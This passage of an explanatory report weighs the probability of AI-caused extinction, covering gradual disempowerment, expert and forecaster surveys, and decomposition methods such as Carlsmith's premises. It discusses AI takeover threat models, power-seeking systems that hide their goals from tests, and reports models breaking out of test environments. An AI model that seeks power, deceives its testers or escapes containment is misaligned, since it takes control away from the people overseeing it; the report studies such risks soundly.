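Disempowerment could also kill people by making society too fragile to survive a shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk. In accumulative risk, AI causes many lesser harms that wear down a society's ability to recover, until some event pushes it into permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the slow build-up of greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much.

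The paper's example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch everybody, and criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. The richest 0.1 percent of people own more than 70 percent of all wealth. Then AI-driven cyberattacks black out large parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer believe any official source refuse to cooperate. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

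In this model, a society can become more likely to collapse even if the shocks it faces don't get worse, because accumulated damage makes it more vulnerable. Suppose a healthy society collapses only in a disaster so severe that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Its chance of collapse over 50 years is about 5 percent. If damage leaves it vulnerable to disasters with a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year, that risk rises to about 92 percent. If a cyberattack then triggered the collapse, the earlier damage would still be most of the cause.

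Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. That interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a much weaker reason to expect it to kill everyone, because the communities that depend least on those connections would suffer least when they broke. The 2040 story therefore supports permanent collapse far better than extinction, since any war or plague that the collapse set off would still have to reach remote survivors.

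*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) offers a sociological critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that they describe societies sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their models, each harm makes the next one worse, but real people also notice harm, organise, go on strike and change governments. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology may open a door but people decide whether to go through it.

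We think this is the best reason to doubt a smooth decline. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose graph of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, but those recoveries play little part in the story. The alarm of September 2026 also fits Jedlička's view, since millions of people reacted to what they expected AI to do long before most of them had lost anything to it.

Opposition would not necessarily make the outcome safer. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. Fear of permanent disempowerment could lead to sabotage, revolution or war, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Conflict makes a gradual, peaceful loss of power less likely, but it could lead to extinction by more violent means.

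The slow pace of gradual disempowerment is also a reason for hope. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. A sudden takeover would not allow this. But the evidence is least convincing in the early years, when workers can still strike and governments still need taxes from wages. By the time everybody agrees that people have lost control, people may have little left to bargain with. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if people first protect their ability to act on it, for instance by keeping human control over ownership, taxation and the right to dismiss AI systems.

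### Falling birth rates

AI might also contribute to extinction through falling birth rates, a route that parts of Critch and Tsimerman's story suggest but their taxonomy leaves out. People who find robots easier to be around than other people might form fewer families. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests another link, which would need evidence to establish. Governments now want births because they need future workers and taxpayers, so they might spend less on helping parents if machines did the work.

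Extinction through low birth rates would be slow. If women had about one child each on average, every generation would be roughly half as large as the one before. Falling from 8.2 billion people to two would take about 32 halvings, or more than 900 years at 30 years per generation. If each generation were a third as large as the last, it would still take about 600 years.

Birth rates would also have to stay low in every community for all that time. If one group kept having large families and its children did the same, it would eventually make up most of the population, which would start to grow again. Low birth rates could shrink humanity and leave it more vulnerable to other threats. They could cause extinction by themselves only if something kept them low everywhere for centuries, such as widespread infertility or an authority that prevented people from having children.

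### Extinction or disempowerment?

We think gradual disempowerment would be much more likely to leave people powerless than dead. People can lose their influence simply because machines work better and cost less. They would die out only if they also lost every source of food or if industry made the whole planet uninhabitable. Extinction would also require that nobody with power cared enough to prevent it, even though prevention might take very few resources.

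Severe disempowerment would not necessarily be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki rate human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low rating describes only one moment. It is hard to tell in advance whether people would regain influence, because they have recovered political rights after long periods without them, though their rulers always needed their labour.

If the loss were permanent, extinction would remain a danger because people would depend indefinitely on systems they could not correct. A later change in how those systems used the land or the atmosphere could kill everyone, centuries after people had last been able to object.

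## What probabilities have experts and forecasters given?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1 percent to 99.99 percent, partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering very different questions. Some surveys count a disaster that kills 50 people, or a financial loss that kills nobody, as a catastrophe, and few include a question about extinction in the strict sense.

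### The newest survey

The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the newest large survey, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. LEAP asks a standing group of people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

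One question was about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, a threshold that a single airliner crash could meet. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50 percent chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25 percent chance by 2031. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. They most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

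Another question was about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by the end of it. With today's population, that means more than 820 million deaths. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
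| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. But some doubted that a disaster could get this large, because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first.

The experts also estimated the risk of a disaster this large from any cause. If AI progress was rapid, they put the risk at 15 percent by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of it to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports no forecast of extinction from this wave, and the most severe event it does report on could leave more than 7 billion people alive.

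In September 2026 the institute also began collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median answer of four leading models to nearly the same question was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. For the two later dates, the models' estimates were between two and three times those of the human experts. Answers also varied between models. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 percent.

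AI models have become good forecasters, which is a reason to take these numbers seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they had likely caught up with superforecasters in July 2026 on a test that scores forecasts of future events once the outcomes are known. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers for that test in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, and the models may partly be repeating what human forecasters have published.

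### A catastrophe that need not kill anyone

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher probabilities for outcomes they also call catastrophic. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. They ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

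The study divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks. Experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and affordable precautions, both averages fell to about 12 percent, and the average for AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes fell by 8 points to 9 percent. All 24 risks stayed above 5 percent even with these precautions.

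The definition of catastrophe explains much of this. An outcome counted if it involved more than a million deaths (only about one person in 8,200), more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. An expensive enough cyberattack would count even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial limit at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

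Axios nevertheless charted these percentages in its article on how AI could kill us all. A reader could easily mistake 21.5 percent for the chance of dying.

It would also be a mistake to combine the 24 numbers as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 percent

But one disaster could belong to several categories, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. They also point out that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

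### Older surveys that asked about extinction

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. It ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament defined a *catastrophe* as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance of AI causing one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2 percent, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 percent among experts and 0.4 percent among superforecasters.

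The tournament counted a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer as extinction (Wash Park Prophet, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, 2023). That is close to the strict meaning of extinction, although Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could revive the species. The organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, puts the median chance of extinction from all causes at 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. AI therefore accounted for roughly half of the total for both groups.

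Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of how often these forecasters expected an AI catastrophe to end in extinction:

- Experts: 3 ÷ 12 = 25 percent
- Superforecasters: 0.4 ÷ 2 = 20 percent

If LEAP's experts also thought that one in four or five catastrophes would end in extinction, their 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 would imply about a 1 percent chance of extinction. We calculated that figure ourselves; nobody gave it as an answer. One in four or five seems high to us, given how hard the RAND team found it would be to reach the last survivors. That ratio would make more sense if the forecasters expected most such catastrophes to involve an AI that had already taken control.

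Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap between the two groups. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42 percent of the experts had attended its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more for people who rarely think about small probabilities. When the organisers asked the public about existential risk in two ways, the median answers were 5 percent and 1 in 15 million.

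AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. The question had no deadline, and because it also covered disempowerment, someone could have given a high probability without expecting humans to go extinct.

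Another question in the survey assumed that AI would come to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on that assumption, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts the share between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the question.

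The results also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on the existential risk from AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 5 percent question. Their mean was 50.5 percent, but they had chosen to attend such an event. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked what worried them most, existential threats were not the main answer. These results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about harms that are happening now.

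In September 2023, a smaller group, users of the forecasting website Metaculus, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16 percent, using the same 10 percent death toll. They gave a 3.39 percent chance of what *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* calls near extinction, in which at least 95 percent of people die within 25 years. That could still leave around 410 million people alive.

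In October 2024, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next decade. Their answers were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 percent. The group combined them into 9.7 percent, using a method that gives high answers less weight than a simple average does. The simple average would be about 17 percent. One forecaster whose reasoning leads to 40 percent counted wars fought with AI, so some of the spread may reflect different ideas of what "due to AI" means.

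The sharpest disagreement over a single question appears in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024 by the institute behind LEAP. The project brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of AI causing one by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent.

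### How well have forecasters predicted AI?

Nobody has been able to check a forecast of extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute has now checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated AI progress. They had forecast AI's scores on three tests and the date of its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

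Four related results are a small sample. The forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not pessimistic about all technologies. Over the full set of 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

Some later forecasts about AI have also been too cautious. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median prediction of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In 2025 the panel had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help solve,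 one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The panel's forecast had implied a 40 percent chance that this would not happen by 2040, though the proof alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for that year were close. The exception was a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and some had expected companies to hesitate to publish high scores.

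If forecasters underestimate AI progress, they may also underestimate the danger. Judging by LEAP's scenarios, an expert who gave the median answers would double their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, from 5 percent to 10 percent, if they became certain that progress would be rapid. That would still be well below the highest personal estimates.

The tournament's results also give no reason to trust one side more than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

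### Personal estimates

Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). His estimate is unusually clear about what it covers, which is literal extinction by about 2036. Shendruk objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them, and also misstates Hubinger's deadline as 2030, six years too early.

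Other well-known estimates are much vaguer. In August 2026 Hinton told CNN that his number was between 10 and 20 percent, which Axios reports as his p(doom) without giving a definition or deadline. Hinton said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99 percent, but the Axios article doesn't specify an event or deadline for this figure either. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gives no number. He considers any guess a wild one but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", the probability of which is also unknown.

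An estimate's meaning can also change as people repeat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include a collapse or a dictatorship. But when the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its AI forecasts, it described Amodei's estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

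Christiano avoided this problem by giving separate numbers for separate events. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he later warned, in September 2026, of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave no number with that warning, so we can't tell how far his estimates have moved.

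### Different questions and different opinions

The table lists the main results roughly in order of severity. The middle of the order is debatable because people might survive permanent disempowerment in good health.

| What AI would have to cause | Who answered, and when | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP, 2026 | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
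| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm | Delphi experts, 2025 | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| Over 1 million deaths in one year | Six forecasters, 2024 | 2034 | 9.7% (range 1% to 40%) |
| Death of a tenth of humanity within five years | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2100 | 5% |
| The same | Four AI models, 2026 | 2100 | 12.3% |
| The same | Tournament, 2022 | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
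| The same | Metaculus users, 2023 | 2100 | 6.2% |
| Death of at least 95% of humanity within 25 years | Metaculus users, 2023 | 2100 | 3.4% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Extinction or an extremely long collapse | 22 people chosen for their disagreement, published 2024 | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptical 0.12% |
| A fall to 5,000 people or fewer | Tournament, 2022 | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.4% |
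| Death of every human being | Hubinger, 2026 | 2036 | Over 10% |

The same people can give very different probabilities when the event or deadline in the question changes. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance of the mildest event by 2050 but a 2 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then. Moving the deadline for that larger disaster from 2030 to 2100 raised their estimate about 17-fold, from 0.3 to 5 percent.

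When people answer the same question, they tend to disagree more about more severe events. LEAP's experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about the mildest event. In the tournament, the experts' median was 6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.5 times for extinction. The concerned and sceptical groups in the 22-person project differed by a factor of about 170, though this overstates the usual disagreement because the organisers picked people with opposing views.

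Differences in definition also can't explain why Hubinger is so much more worried than LEAP's experts. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Anyone who gives a 2 percent chance to AI killing that many people by 2050 therefore can't consistently give a higher chance to extinction by 2036. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times as high as the median expert's could be, and the real gap is probably much larger.

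News could explain some of that gap, since the panel answered before OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments. But the four AI models made their forecasts on 10 September, two days after Hubinger's post, and their median probability for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 was only 6 percent.

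## Why is the probability so hard to work out?

Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because it has never happened. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that history doesn't offer a close analogy either. Forecasters also mean different events by "doom", so their answers are hard to compare or combine. And to estimate the direct routes, they would have to predict the behaviour of an opponent more intelligent than they are.

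### Predicting something smarter than us

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state in which we can't predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do but are fairly confident about the result. Yudkowsky named the concept after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Similarly, the programmers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, but they could not foresee its moves, since anyone who could would have played as well as it did.

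Some people take this as a reason to be confident of doom even though nobody can describe how it would happen. A thought experiment on the same page helps to test this reasoning. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that surprises you is probably better than you realized if Deep Blue made it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

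An opponent's unpredictability is no evidence that it will win. We expect Deep Blue to win because we know that it is trying to, that it plays better than we do, and that chess can be won. The last condition fails in simple enough games such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw against any machine, however intelligent. Yudkowsky (2015) adds in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a beginner who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board still knows what it can't do away from the board.

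In the case of extinction, people disagree about all three conditions, which are that an AI would have a goal that led to our deaths, that it would be much more capable than humanity, and that the physical world would allow it to reach everyone. We think Vingean uncertainty is a good answer to somebody who accepts all three and still asks for the exact method. It also makes RAND's failure to find a reliable method weaker evidence of safety, because the world is much more complicated than noughts and crosses. But it gives no reason to accept the three conditions, and without them it supports only the conclusion that we don't know what would happen.

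Intelligence doesn't remove every limit on prediction. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error that began the size of an atom is as large as the disks the ball hits. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so it would have to avoid plans that depend on long chains of chance events, or prepare for many ways those plans could go wrong.

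### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to approach such a large question is to break it into smaller ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He then estimated the chance that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

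| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
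| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 percent

Carlsmith was least confident about the third and fifth premises. He expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them, though some systems might hide their goals and some companies might use dangerous ones anyway. He also noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People might respond to damage on that scale with recalls, laws or bans long before they lost control of everything.

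In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The note announcing this gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he now considered more likely.

Small changes to the premises greatly change the final probability. If we raise each premise's probability by 15 percentage points, stopping at 100, the result is about 18 percent. If we lower each by 15 points, it is about 0.8 percent, less than a twentieth as much. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell whether a premise given 40 percent should be 25 or 55 percent instead. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates himself, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His best guess also moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which arguments he had in mind.

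It may make sense to move all six figures in the same direction, because their errors may be linked, and only separate errors would tend to partly cancel out. AI Impacts warns that someone who gives suspiciously similar answers to several alarming questions may be repeating one general feeling of doom instead of judging each question. Forecasters would then be too high on every premise if they were gloomy, or too low if they were cheerful.

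More broadly, Carlsmith doubted his estimate because it depended on a very specific story about the future, and such stories usually turn out to be wrong. He was also concerned that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

His argument also ends with disempowerment, which people might survive. Multiplying his original 5 percent by Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover would give a little over a 1 percent chance of extinction by this route.

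### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), approached the problem from the other side. These three philosophers asked what could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful and destroying humanity, and found four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too difficult, so nobody manages to build such AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
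- **Alignment:** people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy humanity.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which has holes. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger gets through all four slices, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. If each slice has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also worked out the answer for people with other views:

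| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Has most faith in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about each slice, but their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

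Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's view unreasonable because each way of surviving faces a serious difficulty. A ban would have to last even though every country could gain by breaking it. Oversight depends on people and off switches that sometimes fail. They conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent. To get the risk down to 5 percent, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of saving humanity would still have to be 75 percent sure that alignment or oversight would work.

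That is a demanding standard partly because it covers a few thousand years. Being 75 percent sure that oversight will work until 2070 is much easier. The definition of destruction is also wider than extinction, and includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

As *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes, most debates assume that humanity will survive and then ask what could go wrong, whereas Cappelen and colleagues do the reverse. They say this puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. We think asking for that explanation is useful, because "something will stop it" is as vague as "something will kill us". But who has the burden of proof doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

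### How the list shapes the answer

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, also use four probabilities, but they arrange them differently. The first is the chance that somebody builds AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people (p₁), and the second is the chance that it takes over (p₂). The third is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃). The last is the chance that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Their formula is:

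p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four of Growiec and Prettner's probabilities are 50 percent, the probability of doom is about 19 percent. Cappelen and colleagues also used four probabilities of 50 percent but got about 6 percent, because they include one route to doom with four obstacles, while Growiec and Prettner include two routes.

The length of the list matters as well. Suppose someone who is unsure about everything gives 50 percent to each item:

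| Items on the list | Doom, if every item has to go wrong | Doom, if any item going wrong is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |
| 6 | 2% | 98% |

Such a person could get almost any answer by choosing what to list, without learning anything about AI.

Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints about long chains of probabilities. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't adjust enough for the earlier stages having happened. They forget other ways of reaching the same result. And they prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

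The first complaint is the least obvious, but a simple example shows how much it can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to make safe, in which case each of four safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing. Otherwise it is easy, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. Considered alone, each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing, which suggests the familiar 6 percent. But the chance that all four fail is:

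0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 33 percent

If the first safeguard fails, we are probably in the hard case, so the others will probably fail too. The correct probabilities of failure for the four safeguards, each given that the earlier ones failed, are 50, 82, 89 and 90 percent. Someone who used 50 percent for all four would understate the risk that they all fail by a factor of about five, even if they labelled every figure as conditional.

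Carlsmith discussed the same problems in 2021. He replied that some events do need many conditions, and that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many. As a check, he restated his argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He accepted that his overall probability was a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because one could happen even if a premise was false. For example, somebody without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might still build one out of scientific curiosity.

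We think this reply convincingly defends using stages, but it can't show that anyone has adjusted each figure by the right amount. An estimate with six careful-looking numbers can easily seem better founded than a guess.

### Adelstein's 2.6 percent

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gave a detailed estimate in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He named five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. Harms put them in his own words, and Adelstein agreed that the paraphrase was accurate:

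| What could prevent the catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could decide to seize power | 10% |
| The usual training makes it safe enough | 70% |
| Other alignment methods work | 70% |
| People catch dangerous behaviour, shut the systems down and ban them | 60% |
| Advanced AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent

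Adelstein doesn't find this reassuring. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but thinks his readers are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. His figure includes outcomes in which people survive but lose nearly all their power.

Harms accuses Adelstein of all three parts of the multiple stage fallacy. Adelstein had written that if we take "the outside view on each step", many of the steps are very uncertain. Harms objects that this is how people end up with middling probabilities. Harms argues that anyone estimating the fourth stage should picture a world where the usual training and the newer methods have both failed, rather than rely on a general sense of uncertainty.

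Adelstein had anticipated this charge. He replied that he had explicitly assumed the earlier failures when estimating the later ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs several things to be true. He contrasted his estimate with the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the path to the nomination into stages, but a candidate who had passed the first three would very probably pass the rest. Adelstein doesn't think the stages of an AI catastrophe are so closely linked.

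We think these probabilities are more closely linked than Adelstein's numbers suggest. He gives the usual training a 70 percent chance of aligning AI, and gives other methods the same 70 percent chance if that training fails. But the first failure should be some evidence that the problem is hard. If it lowered the chance for other methods to 30 percent, the total would rise to about 6 percent. If AI that remained misaligned after both approaches was also better at hiding, and the chance of catching it in time fell from 60 to 30 percent, the total would be about 11 percent. Both 30 percent figures are our own guesses, and someone who expected early failures to frighten companies into trying much harder could defend Adelstein's figures.

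Harms also lists dangers that the five stages leave out. A person could use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, or people could lose power gradually. There may be others nobody has thought of. Adelstein considered misuse separately and put the risk at about 8 percent, so his best-known estimate covers less than a quarter of the danger he sees.

Harms doesn't think readers should adopt MIRI's near-certainty, either. He says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares became so pessimistic because they searched for solutions for years without success, and that a non-expert who became as confident after reading one short book would be making a mistake. Their confidence is hard for outsiders to assess, because they can't easily tell from the arguments how thorough the search was.

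### A small risk every year

Harms mocks the habit of choosing modest-sounding numbers by imagining someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Over the whole century, that person has accidentally predicted a 63 percent chance that everyone dies.

The same arithmetic applies to any lasting danger, such as an AI ruler that nobody could remove. Growiec and Prettner describe that danger with a hazard rate, which is the risk of extinction in a short period if humanity has survived until then. At a steady 1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five. Any steady rate above zero makes extinction certain eventually. Humanity has a good chance of lasting indefinitely only if the rate falls fast enough. If the rate started at 1 percent and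 fell by about 5 percent of its value each year, humanity's chance of ever going extinct this way would be about 18 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a rate that rises. In one version of their model, an AI in control makes the economy grow but can't recognise that the growth is becoming dangerous. The danger increases with the logarithm of consumption, so it rises steadily while consumption grows exponentially. Humanity's expected remaining lifespan is then:

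√(π ÷ (2 × ε × g))

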